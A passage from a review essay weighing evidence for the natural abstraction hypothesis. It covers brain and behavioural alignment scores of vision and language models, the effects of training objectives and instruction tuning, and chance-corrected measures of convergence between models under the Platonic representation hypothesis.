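Here C is the computation used in training, in units of 10^13 operations. The neural score levels off at 0.48, while the behavioural score keeps rising towards a perfect match, though very slowly. Halving the remaining gap would take roughly 100,000 times as much computation. Networks trained without labels showed the same pattern.

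This doesn't rule out a fall in neural predictivity among more advanced networks. The type of curve Gokce and Schrimpf fitted can rise or level off but can't turn down. Their main experiments also used datasets of one to two million images, far fewer than many of the most accurate networks were trained on. The behavioural score is limited too, because it closely tracks accuracy. A network that learns to name objects correctly will probably resemble people on such a test even if it uses different features.

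Later studies of human brains found rising scores. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared 594 vision networks with brain scans of people viewing photographs. Similarity to the brain correlated with ImageNet accuracy at 0.53, and about as strongly with accuracy on several harder versions of ImageNet. The study's measure compares similarity structures directly, without fitting a map from the network to the brain. But the weaker networks could produce most of the rise, so the correlation across all 594 could be positive even if the score fell slightly among the best.

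In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of size more cleanly. They trained four versions of DINOv3, a network that learns without labels, on the same 1.7 billion pictures. The average correlation between predicted and actual brain responses rose from 0.096 for the smallest version to 0.107 for the largest, which had about 50 times as many parameters. Longer training helped more. Training on ordinary photographs of the human environment gave a closer match than training on satellite or microscope images.

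Rising alignment scores should be interpreted as carefully as falling ones. Larger networks produce longer vectors, which give a linear map more numbers to use in predicting brain activity. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a study of language models in which controlling for vector length weakened or reversed the apparent benefit of size. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) separates the responses of the visual cortex into several reproducible dimensions and finds that a model can predict the responses well overall but fail to recover some of these dimensions.

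The evidence therefore doesn't support a general decline in alignment. The fall is clearest for monkey neurons and human importance maps, but the networks compared there differ in many respects. Controlled experiments on alignment with the brain mostly find a plateau or a slow rise. Kumar's group found a clear fall under controlled conditions, but they measured alignment with judgments about distortions rather than with the brain.

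### Four readings of the fall

Where alignment does fall, there are at least four possible explanations, and more than one may be true. They have different implications for the three parts of the hypothesis.

| Reading | Abstractability | Convergence | Human-compatibility | What would single it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks found other abstractions that are equally valid | Holds, but the world allows several good sets of summaries | Fails between people and networks, though networks may still converge with one another | Weakened, because human concepts are only one option | Independently trained networks share the new features, which also work on new kinds of pictures |
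| Networks exploit quirks of the benchmark | Untouched | Untouched, because the networks learned the dataset more than the world | Untouched | Alignment recovers when researchers remove the quirks from the training pictures without adding human data |
| The scores capture limits of primate vision | Untouched | Untouched for concepts, though ways of seeing may differ | Untested, because the scores don't measure concepts | In the same networks, neural and importance scores fall while agreement on untimed judgments about concepts does not |
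| ImageNet accuracy is a poor proxy for capability | Untouched | Untested, because the most accurate networks may not be the most capable | Untested for the same reason | The fall disappears when the same scores are plotted against a broad range of abilities |

There is direct evidence that networks exploit quirks. Linsley and colleagues show pictures in which a network's decision depends on watermarks and backgrounds that people consider unimportant. In the 2023 paper, the parts of an accurate network that best fitted the neurons responded strongly to backgrounds, while the neurons responded more to faces, objects and things associated with faces. ImageNet's labels also contain errors, so some of the highest scores may come from predicting how the dataset was labelled.

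Some backgrounds, though, reflect real regularities. Fish are often surrounded by water, and any good model of the world should include that fact, whereas a watermark that appears on many pictures of one object is an accident of how someone collected them. The network's mistake is to treat the water as part of what makes something a fish. A more general system would presumably learn to separate the two, because it would also have to handle fish on plates and boats on water.

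Quirks of ImageNet probably don't fully explain the reversal. The 2025 paper reports similar reversals when accuracy is measured on harder tests, including ObjectNet, which was designed to control for such biases. If networks were improving only by exploiting ImageNet's quirks, better performance on ObjectNet should not go with worse neural predictivity. This evidence isn't decisive, because networks that do well on ObjectNet were often trained on similar images and may retain some of the same biases.

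Networks' superhuman accuracy is consistent with the idea that they have found other valid abstractions. Linsley and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar strategies could be very useful for tasks such as analysing medical images, where there is no special reason to rely on human vision. But Fel and colleagues considered shortcuts an equally likely explanation of the high ImageNet scores. To show that a new feature is a natural abstraction, researchers would need to find it in different networks and show that it remains useful outside the dataset, neither of which a higher ImageNet score establishes.

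Some of the tests reflect how primates see. The monkeys saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, and the people in the animal experiment had barely half a second to respond. People's importance maps favour the faces of animals and the usable parts of tools, such as the blade of a shovel. These parts matter to someone who has to recognise a face or use a shovel, but they aren't necessarily the most informative parts of the picture. A network can process the whole picture in equal detail and doesn't have to handle the objects in it.

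This reading roughly predicts the slow rise in Gokce and Schrimpf's behavioural score, since the networks' confusions became more human-like while neural predictivity stopped improving. This evidence would be more convincing if the behavioural test measured concepts directly instead of object naming. The brain scores may also have a ceiling that has little to do with concepts. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) finds that when researchers fit linear maps to scans of human visual cortex, the best models predict a person's responses at least as well as other people's brains do. Very different models then get similar scores. Such a ceiling would explain why scores plateau, but not why they fall.

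ImageNet accuracy is a narrow measure of ability, since a network can improve at it without learning about depth, movement or what objects are for. The more difficult tests in the 2025 paper have the same problem because they also test object recognition. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, the models closest to the human visual cortex belong to V-JEPA 2, a family that learned from video without labels. This suggests that ranking models by ImageNet accuracy may miss abilities that matter for alignment with the brain, though one family isn't enough to show that the fall in alignment would disappear under a better measure of ability.

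Of the four readings, the explanation based on benchmark quirks has the most direct support, and ImageNet is so narrow that the other results are hard to interpret. The reading that networks have found equally valid abstractions would most weaken the human-compatibility claim if true, but it has the least evidence so far.

### Training on human importance maps

Researchers can reverse the fall by training networks to use the features people use. The method of Fel and colleagues, the neural harmonizer, adds a second penalty to ordinary training. In simplified form:

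total loss = classification loss + λ × Σ (difference between human and network maps at each scale)

The harmonizer compares the two maps at several levels of blur, so a network gets some credit for using roughly the right region even if it misses the exact pixels. It puts both maps on a common scale and counts only regions of above-average importance. The weight λ sets how much this match matters relative to naming the object correctly.

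In a vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches, overlap with human maps rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and accuracy on ImageNet improved by 4%. These results count against the idea that accuracy requires non-human features, at least for this network. They don't show that human features are better in general, because the maps gave the network extra information about where to find the object.

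Harmonised networks also became more human-like in the timed animal task, although Fel and colleagues had not trained them to match people's decisions. In all three sets of recordings in the 2023 paper, six harmonised networks predicted monkey neurons significantly better than the best ordinary network. The ordinary architecture was therefore not the main obstacle to alignment. The transfer to monkeys also suggests that the human maps capture something primates share, rather than only the habits of people playing an online game.

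But these results show only that networks can learn human-like features, not that they would converge on them without human guidance. People had already marked the important regions in nearly 200,000 pictures, and the training penalised networks for relying on different ones.

If anything, the comparison is mild evidence against convergence in narrow systems. The ordinary and harmonised transformers have the same architecture and learned to classify the same pictures, yet they rely on very different parts of those pictures. ImageNet evidently allows more than one successful strategy. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that a broader set of tasks would largely remove that freedom, which this comparison does not test.

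To test convergence, researchers would have to restore alignment without using human answers. They could vary the backgrounds, add video, or require a network to act on objects as well as name them. If different networks then began to use the same regions people use, the shared features would be much better evidence for the hypothesis.

### A temporary dip or a lasting divergence

The measured alignment scores mostly rise and then fall. This looks like the second half of Olah's curve, where concepts become crisp as networks approach the peak and alien beyond it.

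The timing fits less well. Olah placed the crisp stage near human ability, but neural predictivity peaks at about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, before networks match people. Perceptual similarity peaks much earlier, at about 20% to 40% accuracy on small pictures. These percentages are not strictly comparable, but if a single stage of development controlled all the scores, they should peak at more similar points.

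If networks that excel at naming objects are still weak overall, the fall could instead be the start of the confused stage, which comes before the crisp one. More capable networks could then become more human-like again. But this account doesn't explain why alignment rose before the fall.

We cannot tell from the scores alone whether models are diverging from people for good or passing through a dip. Suppose five successively better networks score 30, 45, 50, 46 and 42. Those scores are equally consistent with a sixth score of 38, if the divergence is permanent, or 48, if it is a dip. Alignment did not recover within Kumar's training runs, which is some evidence against a very brief dip, but only for networks of that size and for judgments about distortions.

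Plotting alignment against ImageNet accuracy leaves almost no room to show any recovery in alignment as systems gain more general abilities, because accuracy can't exceed 100% and the best networks in the 2025 comparison already outperform people on ImageNet. The comparison also leaves out newer general-purpose models, since its four superhuman networks belong to a family from 2023 or earlier.

Examining the networks' internal features would help explain the fall more than measuring alignment in later models. If the networks' concepts are confused, their features should differ from one training run to the next, and greater capacity should make human concepts easier to recover with probes. If the networks have replaced human concepts with better ones, their new features should be precise, useful on unfamiliar data and similar across independently trained networks. A lasting divergence without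 such shared features would be worse for the hypothesis, because the networks would be diverging from one another as well as from people.

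## Interpreting alignment that depends on the training objective

A training objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers, such as the probability a network gives to the correct label. Two networks with the same architecture and training pictures can have different objectives. One might learn to name the object in a photograph, and the other to tell whether two crops come from the same photograph. Under the natural abstraction hypothesis, the choice of objective should make little difference to the concepts of generally capable models. In the odd-one-out task, it affects alignment with humans more than size or architecture does.

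### One architecture, several objectives

Muttenthaler and colleagues made the first systematic comparison. They took cosine similarities directly from each network, without fitting a probe to human answers, so the scores reflect the similarity structure that training produced. ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of 0.099 with odd-one-out accuracy, so it accounts for only about 1% of the variation. The number of parameters was unrelated to odd-one-out accuracy.

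ImageNet accuracy predicted well how often networks found the odd one out in triplets built from CIFAR-100, a collection of labelled pictures whose classes belong to broader groups. More accurate networks are therefore better at this kind of task when categories determine the answer, but not when human judgments do.

Comparisons between networks that differed in only one respect showed what did matter. Networks with different architectures but the same objective agreed with people about equally often, although their ImageNet accuracy varied considerably. Agreement differed substantially among ResNet-50s trained with different objectives.

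Networks trained without labels also differed in how often they agreed with people. SimCLR and MoCo-v2 agreed more often than Barlow Twins, SwAV and VICReg, even though those three did better on ImageNet. SimCLR and MoCo-v2 use contrastive learning, which gives similar vectors to two altered versions of one picture and dissimilar vectors to different pictures. The other three learn only from the matching versions.

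Part of this difference may arise because odd-one-out accuracy depends on how close vectors are to one another, which contrastive training directly adjusts. Another network could contain the same information about cats and dogs and still score lower because its training never arranged the vectors that way. Linear probes reduced the differences between objectives, which fits this explanation. The best layer to compare with people also depends on the objective. For ordinary classifiers it is the last layer, which has one score per label, while for many other networks it is the second-to-last layer.

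Training data also mattered. Networks trained on captioned pictures, or on larger and more varied sets of labelled pictures, matched human judgments better than networks trained on ImageNet. Quantity alone doesn't seem to explain this, since captioned sets ranging from 400 million to 6.6 billion pictures gave similar results. Choosing the categories with people in mind didn't help. Networks trained on EcoSet, a picture collection partly intended to bring networks closer to human perception, matched human judgments less well than ImageNet networks did.

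The ranking also varied with the kind of concept. The captioned-picture models were among the worst on triplets about vehicles, while ImageNet models were clearly the worst on one animal-related dimension. A single average therefore doesn't show which human concepts each kind of training favours.

### Instruction tuning and the problem with prompts

For language models, the most studied change of objective is instruction tuning. A base model is trained only to predict the next piece of a text, and instruction tuning then trains it on examples of requests and good answers. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) compared 77 open models, with 100 million to 42 billion parameters, on 128 objects from THINGS.

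Each model answered 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more similar to a third. The researchers used the answers to place the objects in a 30-dimensional space, then rotated and rescaled this space to fit the human one as closely as possible. The alignment score is the share of variation in the human space that the fitted space explains.

Instruction-tuned models matched people better (t = 5.11). Parameter count had a correlation of 0.45 with alignment, but it was not a significant predictor in a regression that also included tuning, layer width and other properties. Size may still matter, because wider layers are part of what makes a model large. Tuning was also a strong predictor of alignment in a second test, which used 213 words for emotions.

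Every score depends on answers to prompts. Studdiford and colleagues chose this method partly because nobody has a general way to find the layers where a model represents meaning, and partly to give people and models the same kind of test. But instruction tuning trains a model to answer questions in the requested form, which could raise the score without changing how the model represents anything.

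Suppose a base model would make the same choice as people on 80% of questions if it understood them all and answered from its vectors, but it misunderstands half the questions and answers those at random. With two options, it will agree with people 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65% of the time. Tuning that removes the misunderstandings will raise agreement to 80% without changing the model's vectors for any concept.

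Some of the study's results suggest this could be a real problem. Alignment correlated at 0.68 with performance on IFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions. FastText, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector and can't answer questions, also scored high. But alignment correlated slightly more strongly, at 0.74, with a broad test of reasoning and knowledge, so following instructions is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

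### Comparing activations before and after tuning

A better test would give the same words to a base model and its tuned version, calculate similarities from each model's activations, and compare them with human judgments. If the tuned model's similarities are closer to those judgments, tuning has changed the representation. If only its prompted answers are closer, tuning has mainly changed how the model answers.

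*Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) compares models' activations with human judgments of word similarity. For each of 2,539 triplets, at least 17 people judged which of two words is closer in meaning to a third. A model's score is the percentage of triplets on which it agrees with the majority. Guessing gives 50%, and the average person agrees with the majority 82% of the time. The table shows seven of the paper's models, with activation scores taken from each model's best layer.

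| Model and parameters | Base model, activations | Tuned model, activations | Tuned model, prompted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion | 66% | 80% | 44% |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| Minitron, 4 billion | 59% | 78% | 67% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 77% | 82% | 83% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 78% | 80% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 81% | 82% | 82% |
| OpenELM, 450 million | 82% | 81% | No valid answers |

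Instruction tuning changes representations in some model families but not all. Of the 14 models with both base and instruction-tuned versions, the four Qwen models and the one Minitron model gained between 11 and 19 points, while the other nine changed by between −1 and +5. The large gains brought Qwen and Minitron only to about the level of the base versions of Llama and OpenELM, so instruction tuning is not necessary for human-like similarity on this test.

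Model size had no consistent effect on the activation scores but a large effect on prompted answers. The smallest Qwen and Llama models answered no better than chance, though their activations matched the majority 80% of the time. The correlation with size that Studdiford and colleagues found may therefore partly reflect how well models can answer questions.

This comparison doesn't fully separate the two effects of tuning. Linhardt and colleagues prompted only the tuned models, so their results don't show how much tuning improved the answers. The models also saw the words without any surrounding text, which is an unusual input for a base model. And "closer in meaning" is ambiguous. Most people chose "meow" over "rat" as closer to "cat", while "rat" was closer in the activations of every base model. A rat is more like a cat, but a meow is more strongly associated with one, so this mismatch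 isn't clearly a mistake.

Brain recordings also suggest that tuning affects representations. *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (2023) compared 25 base and tuned models with recordings of people reading. Tuning generally improved the match between activations and brain activity by about 6%, but did not similarly improve the match with people's reading behaviour. In *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?* (2024), training on human preferences and values raised similarity to the brain more than increasing model size did. Size also helped: Llama 2's similarity score rose from 0.221 at 7 billion parameters to 0.257 at 70 billion. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also reports a benefit from size.

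### Where size helps

Other results suggest that larger models match people better on some kinds of meaning but not others. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (Hong, Shao and Feng, 2026), 20 people and five language models rated 766 Mandarin words on ten dimensions. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, the models' ratings came closer to people's on eight of these, including perception, space and time. They did not improve significantly on emotion or animacy (how much a word relates to living things).

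A second test makes it less likely that a flat trend means agreement was good from the start. The researchers used the ratings to predict how 22 listeners' brain activity followed that of a person telling stories. In this test, human and model ratings differed most for animacy, emotion and social meaning. Models had improved on social meaning in the rating task, so agreement on ratings can rise while human and model ratings still differ in how well they account for brain activity.

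This is a weak test of the effect of model size. OpenAI has not published the sizes of its models, so the ranking relies on outside estimates, and the models also differ in data and tuning. Each of the four other models was significantly closer to people than GPT-3.5, so that one old model could account for much of the overall trend. All the ratings were also answers to prompts.

E, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, gave the odd-one-out task to three Qwen3-VL models, which process both pictures and text, and found that accuracy depended heavily on the prompt. When the models reasoned step by step, their accuracy was 53.4%, 52.3% and 55.4%, from smallest to largest. When they had to answer immediately, it fell to 41.5%, 40.5% and 37.1%, so the largest model went from most accurate to least accurate.

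That model is a mixture of experts that uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token, so it is not larger in every sense. The older 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL reached 56.6% with reasoning on a smaller sample. The larger Qwen3-VL model does start closer to human judgments if it can reason first, but this is weak evidence that size has this effect in general.

In *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, Fukiage (2026) measured the prediction errors of 25 image and video generators instead of relying on prompted answers. These models learn to recover pictures from noisy versions, so a larger error means that the picture is a worse fit to what the model has learned. Fukiage turned the eyes and mouth upside down in faces and changed the shadows, reflections or light direction in rendered scenes, then checked whether the model's error rose most for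 the changes that people found least natural.

On faces, the best model's errors correlated with human ratings at 0.84 and the median model's at 0.75. On scenes, the figures were 0.64 and 0.33. Like people, the models reacted strongly to the altered features when the face was upright and much less when the whole face was upside down.

Agreement with people generally rose with model size, but not in every condition. Larger models were more sensitive to wrong reflections but did not match people any better on which ones looked wrong. People objected strongly to a reflection of a slightly different colour, while the models responded only weakly. A model can therefore get better at detecting changes in a picture without weighting them as people do.

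### The argument against convergence

Critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis can argue from these results that the way networks organise objects comes at least partly from the task. If a concept is natural, capable learners in the same environment should find it whatever their task. But networks with the same architecture, trained on the same pictures, organise objects differently when their objectives differ. This is a practical version of the pixel game in *Abstractions are not Natural*, where changing the goal replaced "top half" and "bottom half" with "rim" and "middle".

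Differences in representational similarity do not by themselves show that networks have learned different concepts. Networks can weigh the same concepts differently, and the natural abstraction hypothesis requires only that the human concept be recoverable from each. The results would be stronger evidence against the hypothesis if networks trained on some objectives lacked human concepts altogether.

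Defenders can also reply that the hypothesis is about learners that must predict many different things, which a classifier doesn't have to do. Choosing among 1,000 equally likely labels takes about 10 bits of information. A classifier can discard whatever doesn't help with that choice, such as an object's weight or what people use it for, so Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't necessarily apply to it.

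Base language models are a better test of this reply, because the next piece of text can depend on almost anything that people write about. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied only base models in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. They gave each model a few descriptions paired with the right words, then a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite". They used the model's activations after this description as its representation of the moon.

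These representations gave Llama 3 70B an odd-one-out accuracy of 52.4%, a little over halfway from chance to the noise ceiling of 67.7%. FastText reached 43.5%. The Llama representations also sorted objects into human categories such as animals and food with about 91% accuracy. No one had trained the model on similarity judgments, so prediction alone can produce a good deal of human-like structure, though not all of it. The model did worst when people's choices depended on colour or texture.

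### Deciding which objectives are broad

The reply needs a definition of "broad" that doesn't mention human concepts, or no result could count against the hypothesis.

One possible measure is how much of the environment the model has to predict. A generator must account for every part of a picture, whereas a classifier only has to predict its label. But most of the information in a picture is fine detail, and a model could use nearly all its capacity on that. Fukiage found that a generator's error on a single picture was only weakly related to how natural people found it. The two agreed only when he compared an original with an altered version of the same scene.

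A second measure is the range of tasks that a model's representations can support after training, such as judging depth, counting objects and predicting motion. Researchers would need to choose the tasks in advance, without looking at human similarity judgments.

On this measure, existing results give the reply only limited support. ImageNet accuracy generally predicts well how useful a network's features will be for other visual tasks, but it hardly predicts odd-one-out accuracy. If generality means usefulness across tasks, more general networks should have been more human-like. Defenders could fairly answer that most of these other tasks also involve classifying images, but they would then have to name tasks that would count as tests of generality.

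The comparison between SimCLR and Barlow Twins is also hard to reconcile with the reply. Neither uses labels, and neither task is obviously broader, but one model's representations align more closely with people's. Differences in how the models arrange their vectors seem to explain this better than differences in task breadth.

Breadth doesn't explain the differences between the base language models either. All of them learned to predict text, yet their activations agreed with the human majority between 59% and 82% of the time, depending on the model. Tuning closed most of this gap, which counts somewhat in favour of the natural abstraction hypothesis. Tuning typically uses far less data than the original training, so it probably rearranged information that the models already had. A linear probe on the base versions would test this more directly.

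Researchers could test this reply by training one architecture on the same videos with several objectives, such as naming objects, matching altered frames and predicting what happens next. They would rank the objectives by performance on the tasks chosen beforehand, then measure how well probes recover human concepts from each network. If recovery differed greatly among the broadest networks, that would favour the convergent abstraction hypothesis over the natural abstraction hypothesis. None of the studies above varies breadth in this way, so the reply is reasonable but mostly untested.

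### Discovered and taught concepts

A model's representations can resemble people's because the model learned the same structure from its data, or because people supplied that structure. Only the first is good evidence for convergence, but both contribute in most models.

The best evidence would come from models that learn from sensory data without labels, captions or human preferences. Contrastive vision networks come close, though people still took the photographs and chose how to alter them. The response to upside-down faces is also useful evidence because it appeared in generators trained only on ImageNet, which has no category for faces. Larger generators agreed more closely with people, up to a correlation of 0.58. These generators received the ImageNet labels, but no label indicated which way up a face should be. The effect still depends on shared data, since people mostly see faces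 upright and photographs mostly show them that way.

Base language models have discovered their concepts in a weaker sense. Nobody told them how similar a cat is to a dog, but the text they learned from already divides the world into cats and dogs. Their success shows that a learner can reconstruct human concepts from what people write, but not that it would have formed the same concepts without people. The weakness on colour and texture fits this reading. Xu and colleagues compare it with research on people blind from birth, who know about colour mainly by inference and whose knowledge of it differs markedly from sighted people's. Such gaps are consistent with the hypothesis if the information isn't in the data.

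Training on labels and captions teaches a network human categories more directly. If a network learns to separate "cup" from "mug" because people labelled them differently, its agreement with people about cups is little evidence about the world. What it learns beyond the labels, such as which animals resemble one another, is better evidence, though even this may partly reflect the choice of categories.

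Instruction tuning is harder to classify. Its examples probably contain few direct questions about similarity, so any gain in similarity scores is mostly a side effect. In the few model families with public versions from each stage of tuning, Studdiford and colleagues saw alignment rise after training on example answers and after training on preferences between answers. It changed less after training that rewarded answers a program could check. This suggests that the human content of the training matters more than practice at producing correct answers, although the sample is too small to be sure.

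Direct training on human judgments gives almost no support for convergence. E and colleagues trained their models on human odd-one-out choices and on explanations based on 66 dimensions previously extracted from such choices. Accuracy on new triplets rose to 56–57% for all three model sizes, which removed the largest model's advantage. The training did more than tell the models which dimension mattered, since giving the smallest model that information in the prompt had lowered its accuracy from 53.4% to 49.0%.

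Training on human behavior can also change a model's internal representations. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* describes Centaur, a version of Llama trained to predict people's choices in psychological experiments. Centaur's activations predicted brain activity better than the original Llama's did in 94 people doing a decision task, although the training included no brain data. A match with the brain therefore doesn't prove that a model learned the shared structure on its own.

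A rise in alignment across released models could come from better tuning methods, because developers tune most of these models for general use and change their methods from year to year. Base models give a cleaner test. In the activations that Linhardt and colleagues measured, larger base models were not consistently more human-like than smaller ones.

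## Checking whether models really converge with one another

A network's representations may become less like people's while becoming more like those of other networks. That would count against human-compatibility but not against convergence. Scores that compare a model with people or monkeys can't show whether this is happening, so researchers also have to compare models with one another.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

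The best-known claim that networks converge is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in 2024. It starts from the idea that pictures, text and sounds are partial records of one reality, so models that learn from any of them, with any objective, should converge on a shared statistical model of that reality as they improve. The hypothesis overlaps with the convergence part of natural abstraction but includes no claim about human concepts.

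*Brain-Language Model Alignment*, a review of brain-scan studies, describes the causes that Huh's group proposed:

- *Many tasks*: each task that a model must do well rules out some representations. Few representations suit a large number of tasks, so models that learn many tasks have fewer ways to differ.
- *Greater capacity*: a small model may settle for whatever rough solution it can express. Larger models can come closer to the best solution, and therefore to one another.
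- *A bias to simplicity*: among solutions that fit the data, deep networks tend to find simple ones, and this tendency grows with scale.

The argument from many tasks resembles the reply that narrow classifiers are a poor test of natural abstraction. The argument from simplicity gives natural abstraction less support. If the bias toward simplicity comes from how neural networks learn, the networks may agree only because they are similar learners, as the convergent abstraction hypothesis allows.

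Huh's group reported that more capable vision models resemble one another more closely, and that more capable vision and language models also resemble each other more closely. To compare vision with language, the researchers gave a vision model 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and a language model their captions, then checked whether the two models placed the same items close together. Agreement was higher for language models that were better at predicting text.

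### Two measures of similarity between models

*Centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, compares two models across all pairs of items at once. For n items, each model yields an n-by-n table K of dot products between its vectors, after the average vector has been subtracted from each. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables, with each table treated as one long list of numbers:

CKA = Σ K_A(i, j) × K_B(i, j) / (‖K_A‖ × ‖K_B‖)

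Here ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. CKA is 1 when the tables are identical apart from an overall scale. Rotating all of a model's vectors together doesn't change CKA, but stretching them in one direction does.

*Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap* measures how much two models agree on which items are closest to each other, ignoring exact distances. For each item, researchers list the k closest items in each model. The score is the fraction of the k items that appear in both lists, averaged over all items. If k is 10 and the two lists for a lighthouse share three items, the lighthouse scores 0.3.

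CKA is a global measure because it depends on distant pairs as well as near ones. Neighbour overlap is local, so it would not change if all of a model's representations of lighthouses moved further from all of its representations of cats.

### Similarity that arises by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can get higher similarity scores even when they have nothing in common. One cause is width, the number of values in each vector.

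The effect is easiest to see with pure noise. Suppose each of two networks represents every item by d independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Each diagonal entry of K is the dot product of a vector with itself, which is about d. Every other entry is a sum of d random products that mostly cancel, so its typical size is only √d. In a wide network the diagonal therefore dominates, and any two tables with dominant diagonals look alike. Adding up the squared entries gives:

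‖K‖² ≈ n × d² + n² × d

On average, only the diagonals contribute to the top of the CKA formula, and they contribute about n × d². The chance level of CKA is therefore roughly:

n × d² / (n × d² + n² × d) = d / (n + d)

For neighbour overlap, width drops out. If the lists are unrelated, each of the k neighbours in one model has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being on the other model's list, so that is also the expected overlap. With 1,024 items and k = 10, the chance levels are:

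| Width of both networks | CKA | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.43 | 0.0098 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.0098 |

Real networks have lower chance levels for CKA than this, because their activations vary much more in some directions than in others. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that accounts for this by using each layer's effective number of dimensions instead of its width. If two layers each have 100 effective dimensions, their chance level is 100/1,023, or about 0.10.

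The problem remains when networks do share some signal. Gröger and colleagues proved that, for a simple mixture of shared signal and noise, CKA approaches 1 as width increases if the number of items stays fixed, whatever the true similarity. When they compared real vision networks within two families on the same 1,024 pictures, the size of the correction for chance correlated at 0.88 with the networks' combined width.

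Searching for matching layers can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers rarely know in advance which layers to compare, so they often compare all pairs and report the highest score. A 12-layer network and a 32-layer network have 384 pairs of layers. The highest of 384 chance scores is well above the average, by nearly three standard deviations if the scores are independent and normally distributed. Doubling the number of pairs would add only about 0.2 standard deviations, so depth alone has a fairly small effect. But larger networks tend to be wider as well as deeper, and the search can pick out the layers where chance similarity is highest.

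### Correction by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by measuring what chance produces. They shuffle the items of one model, so that almost every picture gets the wrong caption. They use the same shuffle for all layers and again record the highest score over all layer pairs. After several hundred shuffles, they set a threshold τ near the top of the chance scores, so that unrelated networks would exceed it at most 5% of the time. The threshold becomes the new zero:

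calibrated score = (observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

The calibrated score is 0 for anything below the threshold and 1 for a perfect match. Suppose two networks of width 768 have a CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.44, and two networks of width 4,096 have a CKA of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.81. The wider networks have a higher raw score but a lower calibrated score, 0.21 compared with 0.29.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the test that Huh's group designed. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the language model's capability.

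| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a standard formula that removes bias | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The global measures lost most of their growth with capability, but all 204 pairs remained more similar than chance on both global and local measures. The growth in neighbour overlap also appeared with vision models trained without labels or captions and with video models, although small video models showed little of it.

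Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are neighbours. Two models that agree on every distance between items must also agree on neighbours, but models can agree on neighbours and still differ on distances. The new hypothesis keeps the Platonic claim about neighbours and drops the claim about distances, which has less support.

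They also conclude that models do not agree on how close the neighbours are, because most models matched no better than chance after calibration on a version of CKA that counts only extremely close pairs. But the raw scores on this test were close to 1. With such a narrow setting, each item resembles almost nothing but itself, so any two similarity tables look alike and there is little to compare.

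### Whether the correction removes a real trend

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues argued that the correction can itself remove a global trend. Each shuffle takes the highest chance score across all layers, so the threshold tends to depend on the layers with the most effective dimensions, while the real pictures and captions may match best in other layers. If a larger model has even a few layers with a very high chance level, the threshold rises for the whole model and lowers the corrected score for a genuine match in another layer.

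They tested this on four families of language models. The table gives the rank correlation, averaged over vision models, between model size and the highest CKA score over all layers.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In all four families, the threshold followed the highest chance level of any layer pair. The trend persisted in Pythia because the raw score grew by 0.024 with each doubling of model size, while the threshold grew by 0.0063. When Shi's group chose the middle or final layer in advance, calibration did not reverse the trend in any family.

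This is a good reason to doubt that global convergence has been ruled out, but weak evidence that it happens. LLaMA and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, and three models fall into perfect order by chance one time in six. The trends also depended heavily on preprocessing. At the middle layer of BLOOMZ, the CKA trend was 0.70 when Shi's group clipped extreme activations, as Huh's group had done, and −1.00 when they only scaled the vectors to equal length. The trend in neighbour overlap went from 0.84 to −0.92. The local trend may therefore be less secure than its stability under calibration suggests.

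The two groups also got different results for bias-corrected CKA, which has an average chance level of zero for every layer pair. Calibration eliminated its trend in Gröger and colleagues' data but changed it by at most 0.06 in each family that Shi and colleagues tested. One possible reason is that Gröger's group calculated a single correlation across all language-model families, while Shi's group compared models of different sizes within each family. Whether models converge globally is unresolved.

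### Relations and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) objects to the contrast between local and global similarity. Neighbour overlap depends only on which items are neighbours, while CKA also depends on how far apart items are, so comparing the two measures changes both the scale and the kind of information.

To separate these, You and colleagues use a global measure that ignores exact distances. They link the two closest items, then the next closest pair, and so on, skipping pairs that are already connected, until a single tree, called a minimum spanning tree, joins all the items. They then score two models by the share of links their trees have in common. After calibration, this score generally rose with model size, much as neighbour overlap did.

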